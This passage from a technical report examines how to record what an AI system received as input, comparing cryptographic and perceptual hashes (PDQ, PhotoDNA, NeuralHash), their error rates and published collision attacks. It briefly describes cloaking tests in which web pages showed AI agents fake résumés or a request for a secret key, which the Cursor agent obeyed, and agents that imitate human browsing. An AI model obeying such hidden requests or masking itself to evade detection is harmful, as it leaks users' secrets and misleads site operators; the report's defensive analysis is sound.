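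Google's *Audio understanding* specifies that audio files are reduced to 16 Kbps, compared with about 1,411 Kbps for uncompressed CD sound, and that all channels are merged into one. Merging could matter in a dispute over a recorded phone call, because some systems record each speaker on a separate channel. A person with the original file could tell from the channel who agreed to a price, but the model would have to rely on the voices. Google gives a figure of 1 Kbps for a video's soundtrack, so the same speech may reach the model in a different form if someone uploads it as part of a video.

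Trail of Bits left voice systems to future work, so its results don't show whether attackers can exploit audio preparation in a similar way.

### Web pages with a separate version for agents

A server can send an agent a different version of a web page from the one it sends a person, sometimes for honest reasons, so the page can differ before the agent's software processes it. In February 2026 Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for many sites, introduced an optional feature that sends agents a simplified text version in Markdown if they ask for it. People who visit the same address get the usual HTML. The coding agents Claude Code and OpenCode already request Markdown. Cloudflare's own announcement takes up 16,180 tokens as HTML and 3,150 as Markdown. The digest of the Markdown won't match the digest of anything an ordinary visitor saves from a browser. An agent that receives Markdown may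 also never build the DOM, which is what the AIVS-Micro format hashes.

A site can deceive AI systems by showing them different content from what people see. SPLX's *OpenAI's new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025) describes a test with five invented job candidates, each with a résumé on a web page. The page for one, "Natalie Carter", showed an inflated résumé only to AI visitors. OpenAI's Atlas browser gave Carter 88 points out of 100 and ranked her first. When SPLX gave the same model the résumés that people saw, Carter got 26 points and came last, while the other four scores didn't change. In *A Whole New World*, Zychlinski (2025) tested a page that showed a request for a secret key only to AI agents. The coding tool Cursor complied when running each of the three models Zychlinski tried. Both were small demonstrations on sites the researchers built, so they don't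 show how common the practice is.

An agent might avoid such treatment by passing as a person. At least six agents use code and internet addresses designed to imitate human browsing, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. A researcher there argues that site operators can no longer tell agents from people, but that may be too strong. *FP-Agent* (Wang, 2026) compared seven browsing agents with human users on a test site and could distinguish them by how they typed, scrolled and moved the mouse. Cloudflare's bot detection caught only one of the seven. A site that relies on ordinary detection tools would miss many agents, but one that analyses behaviour might not.

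Sometimes the agent's system doesn't visit the page at all. In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) set up 20 websites that gave each visiting program different made-up details, then asked chatbots about the sites. Of the 18 chatbots that gave usable answers, ten repeated details that the sites had given only to search engines' crawlers, the programs that collect pages for a search index. Twelve kept repeating content from the sites both after the researchers took sites offline and after they told all bots to stay away.

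A log entry for 09:00 may refer to a copy that a search engine made days earlier, so an address and a time are weak evidence of what a model read. A useful digest has to cover the text that the agent's software passed to the model. Even then, the digest can't be used to expose a deceptive page unless someone has kept the text, and the site's owner could claim that the agent's operator invented it. Figuera proposes a signed receipt from the site, which would prevent that denial, but an owner who deceives agents has little reason to sign one.

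### Why repeating the steps can give different numbers

Small differences between programs can prevent anyone from reproducing the digest of a prepared input. Suppose software shrinks an image by merging two neighbouring pixels with brightness 100 and 103. One method keeps the nearest pixel and gets 100 or 103. Another averages them and gets 101.5, which one library might round up to 102 and another down to 101. The difference would be invisible to the eye, but the SHA-256 digests wouldn't match.

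*SysNoise* (2023) found that four common software packages (Pillow, OpenCV, FFmpeg and NVIDIA's DALI) produced different pixel values from the same JPEG, partly because some decode it with faster, less exact arithmetic. Resizing methods with the same name also differed between packages, and some hardware decoders added further differences because they store colour in a more compact form. Across all the mismatches tested, including some inside the models themselves, accuracy fell by up to 9.97% in image classification and 10.67% in object detection. These models are older than the ones that now read invoices, so the accuracy losses may not carry over, but the differences in pixel values still make a digest hard to reproduce.

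Recording the name of the library doesn't solve the problem. *Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking*, a 2019 paper, found that the machine-learning library TensorFlow used a fast JPEG decoder by default on some systems and an accurate one on others. According to a software warning quoted in *What means “using a slow image processor?*, a forum thread, version 4.52 of Hugging Face's Transformers library would switch to a faster image processor by default, with "minor differences in outputs". A company that installed this routine update might no longer be able to reproduce any of its old digests of prepared images. Even within one version, the torchvision library shrinks a picture slightly differently depending on whether a program supplies it as an image or as an array, according to a warning quoted in *Unexpected Behavior in Inference Transforms of Pretrained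 Models*, another forum thread.

The final conversion to fractions can also produce different values on different machines. Computers round after each operation, so the order of the operations can affect the result. In the usual 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics chip may combine numbers in a different order from an ordinary processor, so hashing the whole-number pixels after resizing is safer than hashing the fractions computed from them.

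### Where to take the hash

Let *x* be the original file, *v* everything that determines how the software prepares it, including the software versions, settings, model and hardware, and *T*ᵥ(*x*) the resized pixels. An operator could log the digest of the file, the digest of the pixels, or both digests together with *v*.

| What the log holds | What someone with the original file can check | What remains open |
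|---|---|---|
| *H*(*x*) | Whether this file arrived | What the software made of it |
| *H*(*T*ᵥ(*x*)) | Very little without knowing *v* | Which file arrived |
| *H*(*x*), *v* and *H*(*T*ᵥ(*x*)) | Whether this file arrived, and whether it produces the logged pixels | Whether the operator logged the truth |

Hashing only the original suits the supplier, but the company then can't show whether the resizing or the model caused an error. Hashing only the prepared pixels may not identify the original, because preparation discards information and different files can produce identical pixels. Two files that differ only in their metadata date are a harmless example. SHA-256's collision resistance doesn't help, because the pixels are already identical when the software hashes them.

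Logging both digests with *v* is the best of these options, and the second digest adds only 32 bytes. An investigator could confirm the file, prepare it again and see the same pixels that the model received. A pixel mismatch alone wouldn't prove tampering, because an unrecorded difference in a decoder could also cause one. To reduce false alarms, the operator could keep a runnable copy of the preparation software. Trusted hardware could sign a statement of which preparation code ran.

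The company can do all this only for steps it runs itself. When it uses a hosted model, the last steps run on the provider's servers, and only the provider could hash their output. Anthropic publishes code that calculates the exact dimensions of a resized image, but dimensions don't determine the pixel values. The company can get closer by shrinking the invoice to the permitted size itself, setting the API to reject the image if it would otherwise resize it, and logging the digest of the image it sends. Saving that image as a PNG, which is lossless, also avoids the differences between JPEG decoders. Anthropic may still convert the format, correct the orientation and add blank padding, but none of these should make one digit look like another.

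## How perceptual hashes work

Perceptual hash functions start from an image's decoded pixels because the bytes of a file can change completely while the picture still looks the same. According to *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (2022), saving a media file with different encoding settings produces completely different binary content. If a mail program has recompressed one of two copies of an invoice, even a looser comparison of their bytes wouldn't match them.

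Most of these functions follow similar steps, which Twenning, Baier and Göbel (2023) describe in *Using Perceptual Hashing for Targeted Content Scanning*. The software first normalises the picture, usually by shrinking it to a fixed size and often by removing the colour. Next it extracts features, which are numbers that describe things a viewer would notice, such as where the light and dark areas are. It then reduces the features to a short code called the digest. Finally, it compares digests using the matching threshold.

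Each step before the comparison discards information. A recompressed copy can therefore get nearly the same digest as the original, but the digit in dispute may also be lost before the software computes the digest.

### PDQ

Facebook, now Meta, released PDQ as open source in 2019. Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) credits an older open-source function, pHash, as the inspiration but describes PDQ as a separate design.

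PDQ first turns each pixel's red, green and blue values into a single brightness value,

0.299 *R* + 0.587 *G* + 0.114 *B*,

and shrinks the result to a grid of 64 by 64 cells, in which every original pixel contributes to some cell. It then applies a discrete cosine transform, which describes the whole grid as a mixture of wave patterns, much as JPEG does for each small block. Each pattern, from slow shifts between light and dark to fine stripes, gets a coefficient that measures its strength. PDQ keeps a block of 16 by 16 coefficients for the coarser patterns and discards the rest.

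Finally, PDQ finds the median of these 256 coefficients. It writes a 1 for each coefficient above the median and a 0 for each of the others, which gives a 256-bit digest. Doubling a picture's contrast doubles every coefficient and the median too, so no bit changes unless some pixels reach pure black or white. Mild recompression mostly affects fine detail, which PDQ has already discarded.

PDQ compares two digests by counting the bits that differ. Two random digests would differ in 128 bits on average, and Meta recommends treating a difference of 31 or fewer as a match. Programs that resize images differently can produce slightly different PDQ digests of the same image, but these differences usually fall within the threshold.

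### PhotoDNA

Microsoft began developing PhotoDNA with Dartmouth College in 2009 to find known images of child sexual abuse. Microsoft describes the method only in outline. The software converts an image to greyscale, lays a grid over it and assigns a number to each tiny square. The digest is 144 bytes (1,152 bits) long, and people usually treat it as a list of 144 numbers between 0 and 255. In *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, Steinebach (2024) infers from public information that the software first shrinks the image to 26 by 26 pixels and then measures changes in brightness.

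PhotoDNA uses conventional image processing, with no neural network. Microsoft hasn't published the full algorithm, the distance measure or the threshold, according to Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, who ran their tests with leaked code. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2024) reports that companies that use PhotoDNA sign non-disclosure agreements.

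Secrecy may make sense for a scanning service, whose operators don't want offenders to test their images in advance, but it suits an input record poorly because it makes the digest harder for others to check. In the invoice dispute, the supplier could recompute a PDQ digest with public code, but for a PhotoDNA digest it would have to rely on Microsoft, a licensed company or a leaked program.

### NeuralHash

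Apple presented the NeuralHash function in 2021 for a photo-scanning system it later withdrew. The function uses a neural network to choose the features. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021) extracted the network from a Mac and described each step in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*. The software shrinks the image to 360 by 360 pixels, keeps the colour, and scales the pixel values to between −1 and 1. The network, which has 1.8 million parameters, then turns the image into a list of 128 numbers called the feature vector.

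Apple trained the network on pairs of images. If one image was an altered version of the other, such as a cropped copy, the training pushed their feature vectors closer together, and if the images were different, it pushed the vectors apart. Nobody programmed a rule about which details matter, so it is hard to predict how the network will treat a type of image that was rare in its training. Apple hasn't published the training data.

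The second stage multiplies the feature vector by a fixed table of numbers, the hashing matrix, to produce 96 numbers. Each positive number becomes a 1 and each negative number a 0. The matrix defines 96 flat boundaries (hyperplanes) through the 128-dimensional space of feature vectors, and each bit records which side of one boundary the vector falls on. Two vectors that point in nearly the same direction fall on the same side of most boundaries.

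If the boundaries lay in independent random directions, each would separate two vectors at an angle of *θ* degrees with probability *θ*/180. The chance that all 96 bits agree would be

(1 − *θ*/180)^96,

which is about 59% for an angle of one degree and 7% for five degrees. At five degrees fewer than three bits would differ on average, but even one is enough to prevent an exact match.

According to Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021), a slightly cropped, resized or black-and-white copy of an image would have the same NeuralHash as the original. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022) likewise describes Apple's design as looking only for equal digests, although Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel read Apple's documents as also allowing nearly equal digests to match. The blog Educated Guesswork quotes Ygvar, the developer who extracted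 the NeuralHash model, as saying that even the same file can produce slightly different hashes on different iOS devices, because small rounding errors build up over the network's 200-odd layers.

### Three ways to measure distance

Digests made of bits, such as those from PDQ and NeuralHash, are usually compared by Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two digests differ. Dividing this by the digest length gives the normalised Hamming distance, so Meta's threshold of 31 bits out of 256 is about 0.12.

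PhotoDNA's digests are lists of larger numbers, and researchers compare them with the L1 or the L2 distance. For digests *a* and *b* with entries *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ,

L1(*a*, *b*) = Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

L2(*a*, *b*) = √( Σ (*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)² ).

L1 distance adds up the differences, while L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance extended to many dimensions. If all 144 numbers in two PhotoDNA digests differ by 12.5, the L1 distance is 1,800 and the L2 distance is 150. Researchers have suggested both figures as thresholds for PhotoDNA. If only one number differs, by 150, the L2 distance is still 150, but the L1 distance falls to 150, far below 1,800. The L1 threshold therefore allows a larger change confined to one part of the picture than the L2 threshold does.

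Whatever the measure, someone has to choose a threshold. For example, a toy function might produce eight-bit digests, and the log might hold 11001010. An investigator compares this digest with those of three other images.

| Image | Digest | Hamming distance | Threshold 1 | Threshold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recompressed copy | 11001000 | 1 | match | match |
| Cropped copy | 10011000 | 3 | missed match | match |
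| Different image | 11000110 | 2 | no match | false match |

The strict threshold misses the cropped copy, and the loose one accepts an unrelated image. A threshold of 2 would be worse than either because it would produce both errors.

The same thing happens with real images. *MONET* (2026) used pHash to remove duplicates from a large collection of images for training AI. At a Hamming distance of 4, it still found true copies with slight differences in resolution or colour. But at a distance of only 1, it also found groups of unrelated images, such as a bee, a bird, a motocross rider and a coffee mug, each small against a plain background. No threshold would have caught all the copies without also matching unrelated images.

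Thresholds also don't carry over from one function to another. To get a false-match rate of 1%, *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* used a normalised distance of 0.325 for PDQ, or about 83 bits, but only 0.1 for NeuralHash, or about 9 bits. Meta's PDQ threshold is much stricter, at 31 bits, which makes sense because the company checks huge numbers of photos and a looser threshold would produce too many false matches. Madden and colleagues cite earlier findings that many ordinary edits change less than a tenth of the bits, while most pairs of distinct images differ in more than three tenths. A threshold between those two levels would work for most pictures, but a dispute may concern one of the exceptions.

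For PhotoDNA, Steinebach considers an L2 threshold between 150 and 175 a good compromise, but adds that a service checking billions of images might need a lower one. An input record would have to state its threshold in advance, because otherwise each side in the invoice dispute could choose a favorable one after seeing the distance.

### Why tolerance makes collisions easier

A matching threshold makes forgery easier because more digests count as matches. Suppose a function produced perfectly random 256-bit digests. A new image would have exactly the logged digest with probability 1/2^256. But about 2^133 digests lie within 31 bits of the logged one, so if any of them counts as a match, the probability rises to about 1/2^123. A forger who can choose both images would need only about 2^62 attempts for an even chance of a near-collision, instead of roughly 2^128 for an exact one. Finding the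 near-collision would take slightly less work than finding an MD5 collision would if MD5 had no weaknesses.

Those figures are the best case, because digests of real images aren't random. Photographs share skies, faces and plain backgrounds, so a function built to give similar pictures similar digests will give them digests that are closer together than random ones.

It is also logically impossible for a perceptual hash to fully meet the ideal set out in *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NeuralHash* (Bhatia and Meng, 2022), in which similar images always have equal digests and different images have unrelated, random-looking ones. The invoice could be turned into a photograph of a giraffe through thousands of changes, each too small to see. If images that look the same always had equal digests, the digest would stay the same at every step, and the invoice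 and the giraffe would have the same digest. So any function that tells them apart must give different digests to some pair of images that no viewer can distinguish.

A threshold avoids this contradiction by letting the digest change a few bits at a time. But a forger can then check after each edit whether the digest has moved closer to the target. With SHA-256, the forger can't tell from the digest whether an edit has brought the file closer to a match.

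Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel note that it is trivial to find a second, nearly identical image with the same perceptual hash, because perceptual hashes are designed to allow this. They count a collision as illegitimate only if the two images are perceptually different. Their criteria for similar images include having the same composition, shapes and edges, and core content. The $1,200 and $7,200 invoices would arguably meet these criteria, so a match between them wouldn't count as an error by this standard.

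### One digit in a screenshot

Suppose the log holds a perceptual digest of a screenshot that shows the whole invoice at 1,075 by 1,520 pixels, the size of the scan in the earlier example. The digits are about 13 pixels tall. Each function shrinks the screenshot before extracting features.

| Function | Size after shrinking (pixels) | Original pixels per new pixel | Height of the digit (pixels) |
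|---|---|---|---|
| PDQ | 64 × 64 | 399 | 0.5 |
| PhotoDNA (size inferred by Steinebach) | 26 × 26 | 2,417 | 0.2 |
| NeuralHash | 360 × 360 | 13 | 3 |

The digit is smaller than one cell of PDQ's grid. If changing the 1 to a 7 turns 20 white pixels black, and all 20 fall in one cell, that cell's brightness drops by 20/399 of the full range, or about 13 levels out of 255. The other 4,095 cells stay the same. If the change straddles two cells, or the resizing blurs it, the same total change is spread over more cells.

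In PDQ's transform, a change in one cell alters each coefficient by at most 1/32 of that change, which here is 0.4. On a page with blocks of text and white space, the coefficients that PDQ keeps would typically be in the tens or hundreds. A bit flips only if its coefficient was already very close to the median, so the new amount would probably flip a handful of bits at most, and perhaps none, and the two invoices would match at a threshold of 31.

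If Steinebach is right, PhotoDNA's grid is even coarser, and the same 20 pixels would change the brightness of one cell by about two levels. NeuralHash's response is harder to predict because it starts from a larger image and a neural network could in principle react to a small mark. But its designers trained it to ignore small differences, and a digit three pixels tall is barely legible to a person.

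Harmless differences can change the hash much more. If the supplier scrolls down a few lines before taking its own screenshot, every line of text moves to a different place in the grid. A browser toolbar or a cropped margin has the same effect. *MONET* describes pHash as robust to mild recompression, resizing and small overlays but sensitive to crops, flips and colour shifts. A record based on such a function could match the altered invoice but not a genuine one.

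There appear to be no published measurements of how PDQ, PhotoDNA or NeuralHash responds to a changed digit in a screenshot or document, so these results are predictions from the designs. Researchers have tested the functions mainly on photographs. When people use perceptual hashes on pages and documents, they do so to find similar images. Auto Archiver, a tool for preserving web pages, includes a *PDQ Hash Enricher* that computes PDQ digests of images, including screenshots, to find duplicates and near-duplicates. *Analysis and Correlation of Visual Evidence in Campaigns of Malicious Office Documents* (2021) applies perceptual hashing to pictures in malicious files. For both uses, a function that ignores a changed digit is usually better.

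### Audio, video and text

Audio fingerprints describe how the strength of different frequencies changes over time. According to pHash's *What is a perceptual hash?*, the pHash library's audio function divides sound into frequency bands on the Bark scale, which follows human hearing. It produces more hashes for longer recordings, so a short clip can match part of a longer file. The library's developers reported good results with 30-second music clips after MP3 compression or a simulated telephone line. But changing "twelve hundred" to "seventy-two hundred" in a recorded ten-minute phone call would alter only about a second of audio, and nearly all the hashes would still match. A comparison could flag the few that don't, but a brief burst of noise on the line might cause similar mismatches.

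Video fingerprints usually combine hashes of individual frames. PhotoDNA for Video hashes selected key frames, and one matching frame is enough for a match, according to Microsoft's *How PhotoDNA for Video is being used to fight online child exploitation* (2018). This works well for finding an illegal clip hidden in a harmless film, but as a record of what an AI system saw, a match would show only that two videos share a similar frame. Meta offers vPDQ, which counts how many similar frames two videos share, and TMK+PDQF, which also accounts for timing and produces a 256-kilobyte signature, about 8,000 times the size of a SHA-256 digest. Coskun (2006) warned that someone could alter the frames between key frames without changing a hash based on the key frames. An AI model may also sample frames other than those hashed.

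Text needs another approach because it has no brightness or pitch to measure. *Digital Fingerprinting on Multimedia* (2024), a survey, draws on research into finding reused passages and near-duplicate documents. A common technique is to split a text into overlapping runs of, say, five words, hash each run, and count how many hashes two texts share. A 400-word page contains 396 such runs, and changing one amount in the middle affects only five of them, so the two versions still share almost 99% of their hashes. Text has an advantage over images in that software can remove harmless differences, such as extra spaces and line breaks, and then compute an ordinary SHA-256 digest of the rest. Copies that differ only in spacing will then match exactly, while a changed amount will still produce a different digest.

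## How often perceptual hashes fail without an attacker

Perceptual hashes make mistakes even on pictures that nobody has altered to fool them. In a USENIX Security 2026 paper, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel measured how often NeuralHash and PhotoDNA make such mistakes. They treated both functions as black boxes, feeding in images and comparing the resulting digests.

### Collisions among celebrity photos

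The main test used CelebA, a public collection of 202,599 photos of celebrities. The researchers chose faces because images of child abuse, which both functions were built to find, often contain them. They also made four blurred versions of the collection, since people who share such images may blur faces to hide identities. For comparison, they hashed the same number of photos without people, from the PASS dataset.

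The researchers inspected images with matching digests by eye and counted a match as false only if the images looked different. They ignored differences such as brightness, small rotations, watermarks and slight noise. They counted unclear cases as the same image, which favours the hash functions. By this standard, CelebA contains at least 4,629 duplicates that a good function should match. Some are identical files, while others are the same photo with a different filter or two photos of a person in nearly the same pose.

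| Function and rule | False matches | Digests computed before the first | Duplicates missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash, equal digests | 12 | about 70,000 (2^16.1) | 64.7% |
| PhotoDNA, L2 threshold 150 | 1 | about 130,000 (2^17) | 24.1% |
| PhotoDNA, L2 threshold 175 | 32 | about 25,000 (2^14.6) | 17.8% |

These results are for unblurred faces. If NeuralHash's 96-bit digests were random, the first collision would be expected after about 2^48 (280 trillion) digests, according to the birthday bound. Apple told the researchers that it had reproduced their results. The reported share of duplicates that NeuralHash missed may be slightly too low, because the paper's counts (1,559 found out of 4,629) give 66.3%.

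Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel counted a NeuralHash match only when two digests were equal. Accepting nearly equal digests would reduce missed matches but increase false ones. With PhotoDNA, for example, raising the threshold from 150 to 175 found 294 more duplicates but added 31 false matches.

Blurring made false matches much more common with NeuralHash. With heavy blur, the first false match came after about 3,100 digests, and in two cases five different images had the same digest. Heavy blur removes much of what distinguishes one face from another, so some of this increase would probably occur with any function that responds to appearance.

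### The equivalent hash size

NeuralHash's collisions came early because its bits are far from random on faces. In a random digest, each bit is 1 half the time and is independent of the others. On photos without people, every NeuralHash bit was 1 in 35% to 65% of images. On faces, 30 of the 96 bits fell outside that range.

If a bit is 1 with probability *p*, two images agree on it with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². This is 0.5 for a balanced bit and 0.68 for a bit that equals 1 in 80% of images. The researchers multiplied these probabilities across all 96 bits and estimated that the first false match should come after about 2^43.5 digests. That is still more than 100 million times the number it actually took, so most of the gap must come from bits that vary together. On faces, about 14% of bit pairs agreed in fewer than 40% or more than 60% of images, compared with 0.2% on photos without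 people.

It is easier to work backwards from the collisions. The equivalent hash size is the length of a perfectly random digest that would have produced as many false matches as the researchers saw. Suppose a collection has *N* distinct images and an ideal function gives each a random *n*-bit digest. A particular image avoids sharing a digest with any of the other *N* − 1 images with probability (1 − 1/2^*n*)^(*N* − 1). The expected number of images that share a digest with at least one other is therefore

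*q* = *N* [1 − (1 − 1/2^*n*)^(*N* − 1)].

When collisions are rare, this is very close to *N*²/2^*n*, which gives

*n* ≈ log₂(*N*²/*q*).

For NeuralHash on unblurred faces, *N* is 202,599 minus the 4,629 duplicates, or 197,970. The 12 false matches involved 24 images, so *q* = 24. Then *N*²/*q* is about 1.63 billion, and its base-2 logarithm is 30.6 (the paper gives 30.7). NeuralHash's 96-bit hashes therefore produce about as many chance matches between faces as random 31-bit hashes would.

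PhotoDNA's digest has 1,152 bits, but its equivalent size on the same photos is 34.2 bits at a threshold of 150 and 29.2 bits at 175. The 34.2-bit estimate rests on a single pair of images and could easily be wrong by two bits or more.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel use these sizes to predict how often false matches would occur in larger collections. Among 100 million similar faces, about 5.5% would have the same NeuralHash digest as a different image. For PhotoDNA, the share would be 0.5% at a threshold of 150 and 16% at 175. These percentages grow with the collection because there are more images that each one could falsely match. The probability that any two faces match stays the same, at about one in 1.6 billion for NeuralHash.

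### One in 50 billion

The error rate usually quoted for PhotoDNA, one in 50 billion, seems to have started as a target. In 2008 Microsoft, the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) and Hany Farid, a computer scientist who helped develop PhotoDNA, set requirements for technology to detect abuse images. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel quote the requirements, under which the technology had to analyse an image in under two milliseconds, wrongly classify no more than one image in 50 billion as abuse, correctly classify at least 99% of abuse images, and avoid revealing what an image showed.

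Eleven years later, the target was being cited as PhotoDNA's error rate. In *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers*, Farid (2019) told the US Congress that PhotoDNA had an "expected error rate of approximately 1 in 50 billion", but gave no method or source. The European Commission's *implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025) describes the same figure as an estimate based on testing, but cites only Farid's testimony. Microsoft or NCMEC may have run unpublished tests, but Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel knew of no independent and rigorous evaluation.

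They conclude that the real rate is many orders of magnitude higher, but they compare two different kinds of rate. Their percentages are the share of images that match anything in a large collection, while one in 50 billion could be the chance that two particular images match.

If it does, the result at a threshold of 150 is compatible with the claim. The test compared about 19.6 billion pairs of distinct faces and found one false match. If the true rate were one in 50 billion pairs, a test of that size would find at least one false match about a third of the time. But at a threshold of 175, the test found one false match for every 610 million pairs, about 80 times the claimed rate.

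The 2008 requirement refers to classifying an image, which suggests a rate per image checked. If so, PhotoDNA fails at both thresholds, because a scanning service compares each image with a whole list. Farid told Fairbrother (2021), in *Safeguarding Podcast*, that PhotoDNA's database held 12 digests during testing and had since grown to 80,000. If a face were checked against 80,000 other faces at a threshold of 150, about one in 245,000 such checks would produce a false match.

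Companies' own error figures don't settle the question either. The European Commission reports that in 2024 human reviewers at Google rejected 10 of the 1,834 items its hash matching flagged, or 0.54%. Meta restored about 1,800 of the 1.5 million items it acted on, or 0.12%. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel regard Meta's figure as in line with their estimates, but it is a share of the items Meta acted on, so it depends on how much illegal material people upload as well as on how often the hash is wrong. It also includes only the errors Meta corrected after an appeal.

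### Pictures without faces

Neither function produced any false matches on the 202,599 photos without people, which is the most important limit on the study's results. The researchers also acknowledge that CelebA is narrow. Most of its images show faces from the front, and more than 70% show white people. The researchers asked organisations that hold real abuse images to help with a test but had received no positive response when they submitted the paper.

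An older test suggests that NeuralHash collisions also occur outside faces, though much less often. Roboflow's *neuralhash collisions* (2021) reports two pairs of different images with equal digests among 1.43 million pictures in ImageNet, a widely used research dataset: a nail with a snow ski, and a hatchet with a nematode worm. These were reported five years before the natural NeuralHash collisions that Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel describe as the first. ImageNet contains about a trillion pairs of images, so the rate was roughly one in 500 billion, about 300 times lower than for faces. At that rate, the chance of finding a collision in the PASS photos would be about 4%, so it isn't surprising that the researchers found none.

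None of these tests used documents, and there is some reason to expect worse results for them. All four objects in Roboflow's collisions were on solid-coloured backgrounds. With pHash, *MONET* found false matches between patterns of horizontal stripes and between products centred on white. A page of text shrunk to a small grid is mostly faint stripes on white, so two unrelated invoices may well match by chance more often than two holiday photos would.

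### Steinebach's more favourable results

Steinebach found no false matches for PhotoDNA at any threshold up to 200, and almost every recompressed copy matched. One part of the test used 2,000 photos of cheerleaders in similar poses, each resized to 400 pixels on its longer side. The table shows how many altered copies still matched their originals.

| Change to the copy | Threshold 150 | Threshold 175 | Threshold 250 |
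|---|---|---|---|
| Saved as a low-quality JPEG | 98.7% | 99.55% | 100% |
| Shrunk to 200 pixels | 98.7% | 99.55% | 100% |
| 4 rows and columns cropped | 96.25% | 98.6% | 99.95% |
| 9 rows and columns cropped | 16.45% | 55.95% | 98.85% |
| 19 rows and columns cropped | 0% | 0% | 5.4% |

Steinebach's test was too small to detect false matches as rare as those Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found, so the two studies conflict less than Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel say. In the larger of two searches for false matches, Steinebach compared 600 random images with a set of 160,000, making about 96 million comparisons. Even if every image had been a face, the rate that Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found at a threshold of 175 would have produced only 0.16 false matches on average.

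The missed-match rates measure different things because Steinebach made copies of known files, while the duplicates in CelebA included separate photos of nearly the same pose. Failing to match two separate photos isn't necessarily a mistake that matters for an input record. Steinebach's figures are probably the better guide for an invoice that someone has only recompressed.

With cropping, by contrast, the size of the crop relative to the picture matters most. When Steinebach removed nine rows and columns from larger images, most of them 640 pixels long, about 87% still matched at a threshold of 150. On the invoice scan, which is 1,520 pixels tall, the crop that stopped most of the cheerleader photos from matching would correspond to a strip of about 34 pixels. A person trimming the margin of a screenshot could easily remove that much.

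### One file against one entry

A scanning service compares every upload with every item in its registry, so even a tiny error rate produces many false matches. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) calculates that an unregistered image checked against *N* known images will produce *Np* false matches on average, where *p* is the probability of a false match in each comparison. The paper concludes that a service with millions of items needs a *p* of one in 10 million or lower.

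Farid estimated in 2019 that Facebook received about a billion uploads a day. Checking a billion faces a day against a list of 80,000 would produce about 4,100 false matches daily at PhotoDNA's threshold of 150, and about 131,000 at 175. Real uploads include many pictures without faces, so the actual numbers of false matches would be lower.

In the invoice dispute, *N* is 1 because an investigator compares the supplier's one file with one entry. Even at a threshold of 175, two unrelated faces would match once in 610 million comparisons. A company that checked 1,000 files a day, each against its own entry, would average one chance match in about 1,700 years. If the investigator didn't know which entry to check and searched ten years of records, or 3.65 million entries, the expected number of chance matches would still be 0.006.

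These numbers apply to unrelated images, but the images in a dispute are usually related. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested fingerprints on product photos from Amazon listings and found that near-copies accounted for most of the false matches. A supplier's invoices are near-copies of one another because they share a template, so the search through ten years of records might find dozens of matches, all from the same supplier. A match is strong evidence that the image is not an unrelated picture, but very weak evidence that it is one particular invoice rather than another from the same supplier.

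Missed matches matter much more for a record than for a scanner. As Farid told Fairbrother, people who trade abuse images usually have hundreds or thousands of them, and a single match can be enough for a search warrant. If PhotoDNA had a 24.1% chance of missing each known image, independently of the others, someone who uploaded ten of them would escape detection less than once in a million times. But the supplier has only one invoice, and a missed match could cost it $6,000.

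How much a failed match should count against the supplier depends on what happened to the supplier's copy. Suppose a genuine copy fails to match with probability *m*, while an unrelated image practically always fails. A failed match then multiplies the odds that the file is unrelated by 1/*m*. With Steinebach's figures for a threshold of 150, this factor is about 77 if the copy was only recompressed, so a failed match is fairly strong evidence. If the copy also lost nine rows and columns, the factor is 1.2, and a failed match is almost no evidence. The supplier may not know which happened, particularly if the file passed through several programs.

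Harmless processing can also cause unexpected failures. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that adding an invisible watermark to images pushed 62% of them past the matching threshold of ISCC, a standardised perceptual hash.

*Dataset Collections* (2026) also found that matches were more reliable than failed matches, in this case for 3D medical images. The paper paired images with their nearest candidates by perceptual hash and checked 5,000 of these pairs by hand. Of the pairs within the threshold, 99% were true duplicates. But about a quarter of the pairs beyond the threshold were also duplicates, and most of those were only slightly beyond it.

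Because chance matches are rare in a one-to-one check, an input record can use a looser threshold than a scanning service. At a threshold of 250, PhotoDNA matched nearly 99% of the copies that had lost nine rows and columns, and only 0.3% of the cheerleader photos matched a different photo in the set. The looser threshold would protect an honest supplier from a false mismatch when a copy had lost part of its margin. However, it would not distinguish a $1,200 invoice from a $7,200 one, and it would make a match easier to forge.

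## Published attacks that force false matches or missed matches

*White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) describes attacks that produce exact PhotoDNA collisions in seconds or minutes on a personal laptop. Earlier attacks took hours and produced only near-collisions. The new attacks can also alter an image so that it no longer matches the original, though the two look identical to people. Their success rates were at or close to 100%.

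The difficulty of an attack depends partly on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the function's internal workings and can calculate how a change to an image will affect its digest. A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the resulting digests. Researchers call each submission a query, and often measure a black-box attack by how many queries it needs.

### A mathematical description of PhotoDNA

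Microsoft hasn't published PhotoDNA's algorithm, so Deryck and colleagues began by writing the first mathematical description of it. They call their version Alleged PhotoDNA. It gave the same digests as the original for a large database of test images, and they tried their attacks on both.

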